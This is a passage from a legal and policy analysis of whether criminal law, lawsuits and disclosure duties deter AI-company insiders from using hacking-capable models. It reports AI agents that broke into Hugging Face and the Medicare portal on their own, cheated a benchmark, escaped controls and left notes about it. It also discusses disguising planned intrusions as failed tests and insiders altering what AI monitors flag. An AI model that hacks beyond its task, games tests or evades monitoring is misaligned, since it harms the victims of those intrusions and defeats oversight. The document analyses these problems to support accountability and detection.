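Secretly reading private data is already feasible. OpenAI's models took non-public data from Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without anyone intending it. A particular official's messages would be harder to reach than a statistics website, but an insider who set out to read them would have a clear goal and time to prepare.

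Secret changes are feasible where few people check the results, as in a small agency's records or the instructions of an AI assistant that nobody compares with another. They are harder to make at banks and rival AI developers, which check much more. Altering an AI model to secretly favour one person and still pass independent tests probably requires better AI than Forethought saw in 2025. It is unclear how much closer the models of 2026 are to being able to do this.

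An insider could also disrupt a hospital or a payment network for days. This might bring in a ransom, but past cases give little reason to expect lasting political concessions.

Seizing military force through hacking isn't feasible yet. It would require armed forces that can operate without people, software that most of their machines share, and a lead in hacking capability so large that defenders couldn't find the same flaws first. No developer is known to have a lead close to that large in 2026, but a lead of a few months might still be enough for someone to break into a regulator's email and read it for a year. The regulator might never find out, whereas the public would hear about a coup or a payment failure the same day.

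## What criminal law and disclosure duties reach

Secretly reading a regulator's email for a year is a crime in the United States, Britain and most other countries, even if an AI model does the hacking. But the fifth premise can hold without any legal loophole if an insider expects that nobody will prove what they did, or that a conviction would come too late to matter.

### An insider who picks the target

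The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. If an executive told a model to get into 50 officials' email accounts, prosecutors would have to prove that the executive meant to get in, knew they had no permission, and obtained information. They wouldn't have to prove that the messages were secret or that the executive made money. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Alston & Bird, predicts that courts will treat the model as a tool in such a case, because the break-in follows directly from the user's instructions.

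Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar offence. A person commits it by making a computer do something, intending to get access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. They don't need to have a particular computer in mind, so someone who tells a model to break in wherever it can could be guilty even if the model picks the target.

| What the insider does | Longest US sentence under the CFAA, first offence | Longest UK sentence |
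|---|---|---|
| Reads a regulator's email | 1 year, or 5 if it was for financial gain or to further another crime | 2 years, or 5 if it was to help commit another serious crime |
| Shuts down a payment network | 10 years | 10 years, or 14 for serious damage to the economy |
| Demands money not to shut it down | 5 years | 14 years, under the law on blackmail |
| Makes an exploit, intending to use it | No specific offence | 2 years |

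The CFAA's extortion clause covers people who try to extort money or any "other thing of value" by threatening to damage a computer, or to take or reveal information from it. The clause would easily cover a group that used such a threat to demand $10 million from a payment network. If the group instead demanded that parliament drop a law, prosecutors would have to argue that parliament's vote was a thing of value. They could still charge the group for any attack it carried out.

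The clause doesn't cover an executive who delays a bank's access to a defensive model, because the executive hasn't threatened to damage a computer or take information. Competition law or ordinary extortion law might apply in an extreme case, but companies are mostly free to choose their customers.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed another part of the CFAA, which covers people who have some access to a computer but exceed it. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. The court ruled that this wasn't a CFAA offence because he was allowed to use the database, whatever his motive. Under the ruling, a person exceeds their access only by entering files or other parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

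An AI researcher who uses an internal model for private ends is in much the same position as Van Buren. If the company lets the researcher use the model, misusing it probably isn't hacking under the CFAA. Using it to break into a ministry's computers still is, because the ministry never gave permission. Copying a list of vulnerabilities that the researcher is allowed to read probably isn't hacking either, but it may be theft of trade secrets, the crime Williams admitted.

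A chief executive might claim to be working for a government. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised activity by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so a real agreement with an agency could protect the executive in the United States, even if the target was a friendly country's regulator. A false claim would be no defence, even if it had convinced the company's staff.

### Finding or holding an exploit

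The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not make it a crime to find a flaw in software or write an exploit for it. It does cover attempts and conspiracies, and selling passwords with intent to defraud. An insider in California who builds a private store of exploits without using them has probably not yet committed a federal hacking crime.

British law can apply earlier, before any hacking takes place. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or obtain an "article", which includes a program or data, intending that someone use it for hacking. Supplying an exploit is also an offence if the supplier believes the buyer is likely to use it that way. An employee in London who uses a model to write an exploit for a minister's email account can be convicted once the exploit exists, if prosecutors can prove what it was for.

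Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, goes slightly further. Countries that join agree to make it a crime to possess a program designed mainly for hacking, if the owner intends someone to use it for that. They can opt out of much of the article, and the United States opted out of part of it when it joined. The article excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting computers.

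None of these laws makes it a crime for an AI company to keep a file of thousands of unpatched flaws while it reports them. If they did, much ordinary security work would be illegal. But an insider's private copy of that file may be identical, differing only in the purpose for which it is held. Police would usually learn that purpose from messages, payments or an attack, so a law against holding exploits mostly adds a charge against someone they already suspect.

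The insider might also claim to be doing research. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the CFAA for good-faith security research, though the policy excludes anyone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owners. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that a bad actor could still pretend to be protecting other people's systems. An insider on a security-testing team could pretend this more easily than most people.

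### When no human chose the target

The law is much less settled when a model breaks into a system on its own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. In July 2026 the law firm Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability under the CFAA when an AI agent hacks autonomously.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, wouldn't consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as the law stands. Nobody at OpenAI asked its models to attack Hugging Face, and the department's rules require prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

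In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggest a possible way around this. Part of the CFAA covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and "recklessly" cause damage. The lawyers argue that it could be reckless to switch off a powerful model's safeguards and test it with even a limited connection to the internet.

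But the recklessness in that clause concerns the damage, and the access still has to be intentional. Voss (2026) makes this point in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, and the clause's wording supports it, although Voss is a software developer and not a lawyer. Cohen and colleagues also cite the case of Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread much further than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he hadn't meant to cause damage. However, Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and OpenAI's staff apparently had no such intention.

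Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* takes the opposite view of intent, arguing that the models deliberately tried to get into Hugging Face and that the CFAA requires purpose but not malice. This leaves the problem of whom to charge, because a court can't imprison a model. The article concedes that OpenAI and its staff have a very good case that they aren't criminally responsible.

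If a human employee had broken in to cheat on a company test, OpenAI would probably be liable for what the employee did. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators on 30 September that reports on the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But the law doesn't treat models as employees. Voss cites the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who thinks a new rule should make developers pay for any harm their frontier models cause, however careful they were, as companies that use explosives do.

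A company may find it harder to claim surprise each time this happens. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon, told Johnson that only the first company could say it didn't know its models would behave like this. Even OpenAI had some warning. In May its researchers co-wrote the paper on ExploitGym, the benchmark its models later tried to cheat on. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 210 tasks, but 90 of them didn't count because it had used a different flaw from the intended one. Voss notes that OpenAI's normal safety filters, when turned on, blocked every exploit attempt. OpenAI ran the July test with reduced safeguards.

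Older cases suggest how much warning prosecutors would need. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares three deaths or groups of deaths:

- In Indiana, prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew about the design flaw, but the jury acquitted the company.
- In Arizona, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been watching a video, and not the car company.
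- In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and she had ignored repeated warnings.

These cases involved killings, for which recklessness can be enough to convict. For hacking, prosecutors would still have to show intentional access, perhaps by arguing wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. An executive who lets models run with monitoring off, and tells staff not to report which systems the models access, would be much more exposed to prosecution than one whose safeguards failed.

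Britain has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the basic hacking offence requires intent to gain unauthorised access, so it may not cover a company that carelessly releases a system that then breaks into someone's computers. An insider who has chosen a target benefits from this uncertainty only if the break-in can pass for such an accident.

### Lawsuits, inquiries and proposed laws

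Civil cases are easier to bring because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. California also has a law, in force since January 2026 and applying only to civil cases, that stops AI developers from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

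Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity may set a precedent. Perplexity's browser agent logged into Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. A court ordered Perplexity to stop, then an appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, which was still pending in July, according to Alston & Bird. Because Perplexity deliberately sent its agent to Amazon, a win for Amazon wouldn't settle how the law applies when nobody chose the target.

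On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) identifies the group as Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and says the suit relies on California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

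State governments had already begun to investigate. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Alabama demanded documents to find out whether the company had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena. In the same week, reports appeared that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to expand its own inquiry into AI developers (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

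California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It calls the break-in OpenAI's attack, but the state is suing under its unfair business practice and public nuisance laws, not a hacking law, so it may not have to prove intent. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI said the suit appears to single it out.

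California is seeking a court order and $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which is very little money for OpenAI. A different way of counting could make the penalty much larger. An order to monitor tests properly would probably do more to stop insiders than the fine.

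The federal government has concentrated on deliberate misuse. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, tells the attorney general to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally. It creates no new crimes. An insider who uses a model to break into a ministry's computers fits that description, so the order may matter more for insiders than for accidents.

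Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to amend the CFAA through their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report, an operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

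The bill would add little to the charges against an insider who chose a target, because the CFAA already covers deliberate intrusions. Its main effect would be to give the insider's employer a strong reason to monitor its staff. An insider could also gain less by making an intrusion look accidental, since some accidental intrusions would become crimes. But Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

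Two other bills are less relevant to insiders. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026), but the department would first have to know that an insider was using such a system.

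| Measure | Latest known step | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | People who use AI to hack |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Developers of dangerous systems |
| Law group's suit against OpenAI | Filed 29 September | The company |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduced by 1 October | Operators and developers |
| CLAIM Act | Announced 7 October | Developers |
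| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed 16 November | The company |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of the three bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Telling a deliberate break-in from an accident

An insider could try to pass off a deliberate break-in as another failed test. If investigators can get the company's records, they may be able to tell the difference.

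| Evidence | Suggests an accident | Suggests a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | An ordinary task or test with no outside target | A named target, or a task nobody needed |
| The model's reasoning and notes | The model picks the target to finish its task | The target comes from the user |
| Safeguards and network settings | The same as in similar runs | Someone changed them for this run |
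| Stolen data | Nobody opens it before the investigation | Someone reads it or acts on it |
| Response | Staff keep the records and warn the victim | Someone deletes records or delays the warning |

The 15 attorneys general seem to have had this sort of evidence in mind when they asked OpenAI to keep the notes its agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

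The choice of target can also be strong evidence that a break-in was deliberate. Suppose 1 in 100 break-ins by a company's models is deliberate, and that deliberate break-ins hit the company's regulator half the time, while accidental ones hit it once in 10,000 times. If a model breaks into the regulator, the odds are then about 50 to 1 that somebody intended it (0.01 × 0.5 against 0.99 × 0.0001).

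An intrusion into the regulator's systems is less likely to have been planned if the model had a reason to be near them. OpenAI's agent, for example, reached the Medicare portal while researching medical spending. If a model was researching AI regulation, perhaps one in ten accidental intrusions would hit the regulator, and the chance that somebody planned the intrusion would fall to about 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why investigators should find out who set the task and whether anyone used the results.

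Paperwork is less reliable. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record a test's risks, the containment measures and who approved them, because the record can help defend against a charge of recklessness. An honest company should do this anyway, but an insider can write a convincing risk assessment before a planned break-in, and a chief executive can have someone else sign it.

The disguise is also hard to repeat. Investigators might believe that one test went wrong, but they would be more suspicious if three tests in a year hit organisations that the same executive was fighting. An insider who used a stored exploit without running the model would have no failed test to blame.

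Someone first has to look at the evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions testimony to Congress from evaluators such as METR that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. An AI monitor can read far more transcripts than people can, but a person with authority over it may be able to change what it flags.

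### How much punishment an insider should expect

A simple way to estimate how strongly the law deters someone is to multiply four things:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of conviction × sentence

Suppose an insider breaks into a regulator, which has a 30% chance of noticing. If it notices, investigators have a 50% chance of identifying the person responsible, which is called attribution. If they do, prosecutors have a 70% chance of a conviction, and the sentence is seven years, close to the 87 months that Williams received. The expected sentence is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 7, or about 0.7 years.

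An insider who expects to gain years of influence may accept a roughly 10% chance of going to prison. People don't calculate so neatly, and many would never consider the crime, but Williams kept stealing for three years while his job paid him far more than the thefts did.

Better monitoring would raise the expected penalty more than a longer sentence plausibly could. If detection rose to 60% and attribution to 90%, the expected penalty would be about 2.6 years. A judge would have to impose a 25-year sentence to reach the same figure through sentencing alone. Criminologists also generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

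The risk of conviction also grows over a campaign. If each of ten break-ins carries an independent 10.5% chance of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction is about 67%.

The calculation assumes that the insider has no power over the people who investigate, prosecute and judge the case, which may not stay true. An insider who read a prosecutor's email would know which evidence to explain away. In Forethought's scenario, a president who had taken control of the military could dismiss prosecutors or pardon everyone involved. If the chance of conviction fell from 70% to 10%, the expected penalty would drop to 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

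The law therefore deters least where success would do the most harm. Plotters still face punishment if a coup fails, and they have to take that possibility seriously. But if they are confident enough of success, the prospect of controlling the courts makes the attempt more attractive and punishment less likely.

An insider may also go unpunished if the break-in stays secret long enough, because American prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges. Prosecution is slower when the break-in crosses a border. If an executive in California read an Australian regulator's email, Australia would need American help to obtain the records and extradite the suspect.

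A conviction also may not undo the crime's effects. A court can order an offender to pay compensation, as one ordered Williams to, but it can't take back exploits that a broker has already resold. The regulator that chose annual inspections could reopen its decision once it learned that the company had read its email, but by then the company might have had several years of lighter inspection.

The law may deter an executive's helpers more than the executive, because the helpers gain less from the plan and can often get a lighter sentence by testifying. In the case against Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, the chief executive pleaded guilty and gave evidence against others, according to Just Security. An executive who needs three researchers has to trust that none of them will testify.

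However, helpers have to know roughly what they are helping with, and they are usually guilty of aiding a crime only if they meant it to succeed. Just Security contrasts Backpage with FedEx, which prosecutors accused of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. The government dropped the case during the trial, after the judge doubted it could prove that FedEx intended the drugs to be distributed illegally. An administrator who sets up unmonitored access because the chief executive calls it a confidential project has probably committed no crime, and so risks little by refusing to ask questions.

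### Duties that apply before any crime

Some laws require companies to report risks or incidents even if nobody has committed a crime. These laws could help with detection, the weakest part of the calculation, but most of them don't deal with a private store of hacking capability or an insider's use of a model.

| Law | Main duty | Would it reveal a private store? | Would it reveal an insider's use of a model? |
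|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Plans for internal use, summaries of its risks, reports of critical incidents | No | Only in rare cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with faster incident reports | No | Only in rare cases |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | No | If the developer finds a serious incident |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Software makers report flaws that attackers are using | No | It may reveal the flaw but not the person |
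| Whistleblower laws | Protection for staff who report | If a colleague knows and speaks | If a colleague knows and speaks |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual because it explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, including those from models used only internally, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of those internal risks. An official could learn from the summary that a company has a strong hacking model, but the summary wouldn't list the flaws the model found or the people who used it.

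The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of what an insider would do. It covers only harm from a single incident that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Cyberattacks count when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a human directs may fall outside that part of the definition, even though it is more clearly a crime. Companies must report critical incidents within 15 days, but secretly reading a regulator's email would almost certainly not qualify as a critical incident.

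New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. That would help after a disaster the company had noticed, but not with an intrusion it hasn't found or one its chief executive is hiding.

California has since added two laws on AI audits and independent safety assessments, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Outside assessors could help by comparing internal models' transcripts with the flaws a company had reported. An assessment based on the company's written policies would miss an insider who ignored them.

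The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models from theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise during development. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that much of its work with an unreleased model is exempt. Even if the Act applies, the developer can report only the incidents it knows about.

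The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products, from phones to industrial controllers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and a fuller report within 72 hours. If an insider used a Chrome flaw against a ministry and Google found out, Google would have to report it. Anthropic wouldn't have to report a Chrome flaw that its model found, because it doesn't make Chrome.

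From December 2027 a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its own product will also have to tell whoever maintains the component. This could cover some of the flaws an AI company finds in open-source software it builds into its products, but it wouldn't cover the other flaws the company holds.

A law could instead require anyone who finds a serious flaw to report it to the software's maker within a fixed time, and let auditors check the reports against the model's transcripts. That would directly address private stores of unreported flaws, though maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. Any central list of unfixed flaws would also be a target for thieves and spies. Security experts made this criticism of the Cyber Resilience Act while the EU was drafting it.

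Whistleblowers have the best chance of exposing an executive who needs other people's help to misuse the capability. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. The company's officers and directors normally see these reports, except any officer the report accuses. California's general employment law already protects employees who report crimes to the authorities, including ordinary hacking. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

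These protections help less at an outside security firm, whose staff may not count as the developer's employees under SB 53. They also help only if someone other than the wrongdoer knows what is happening. Any of the three researchers an executive recruits could report the plan, but a researcher acting alone on a security-testing team might have no colleague who knew enough to report anything.
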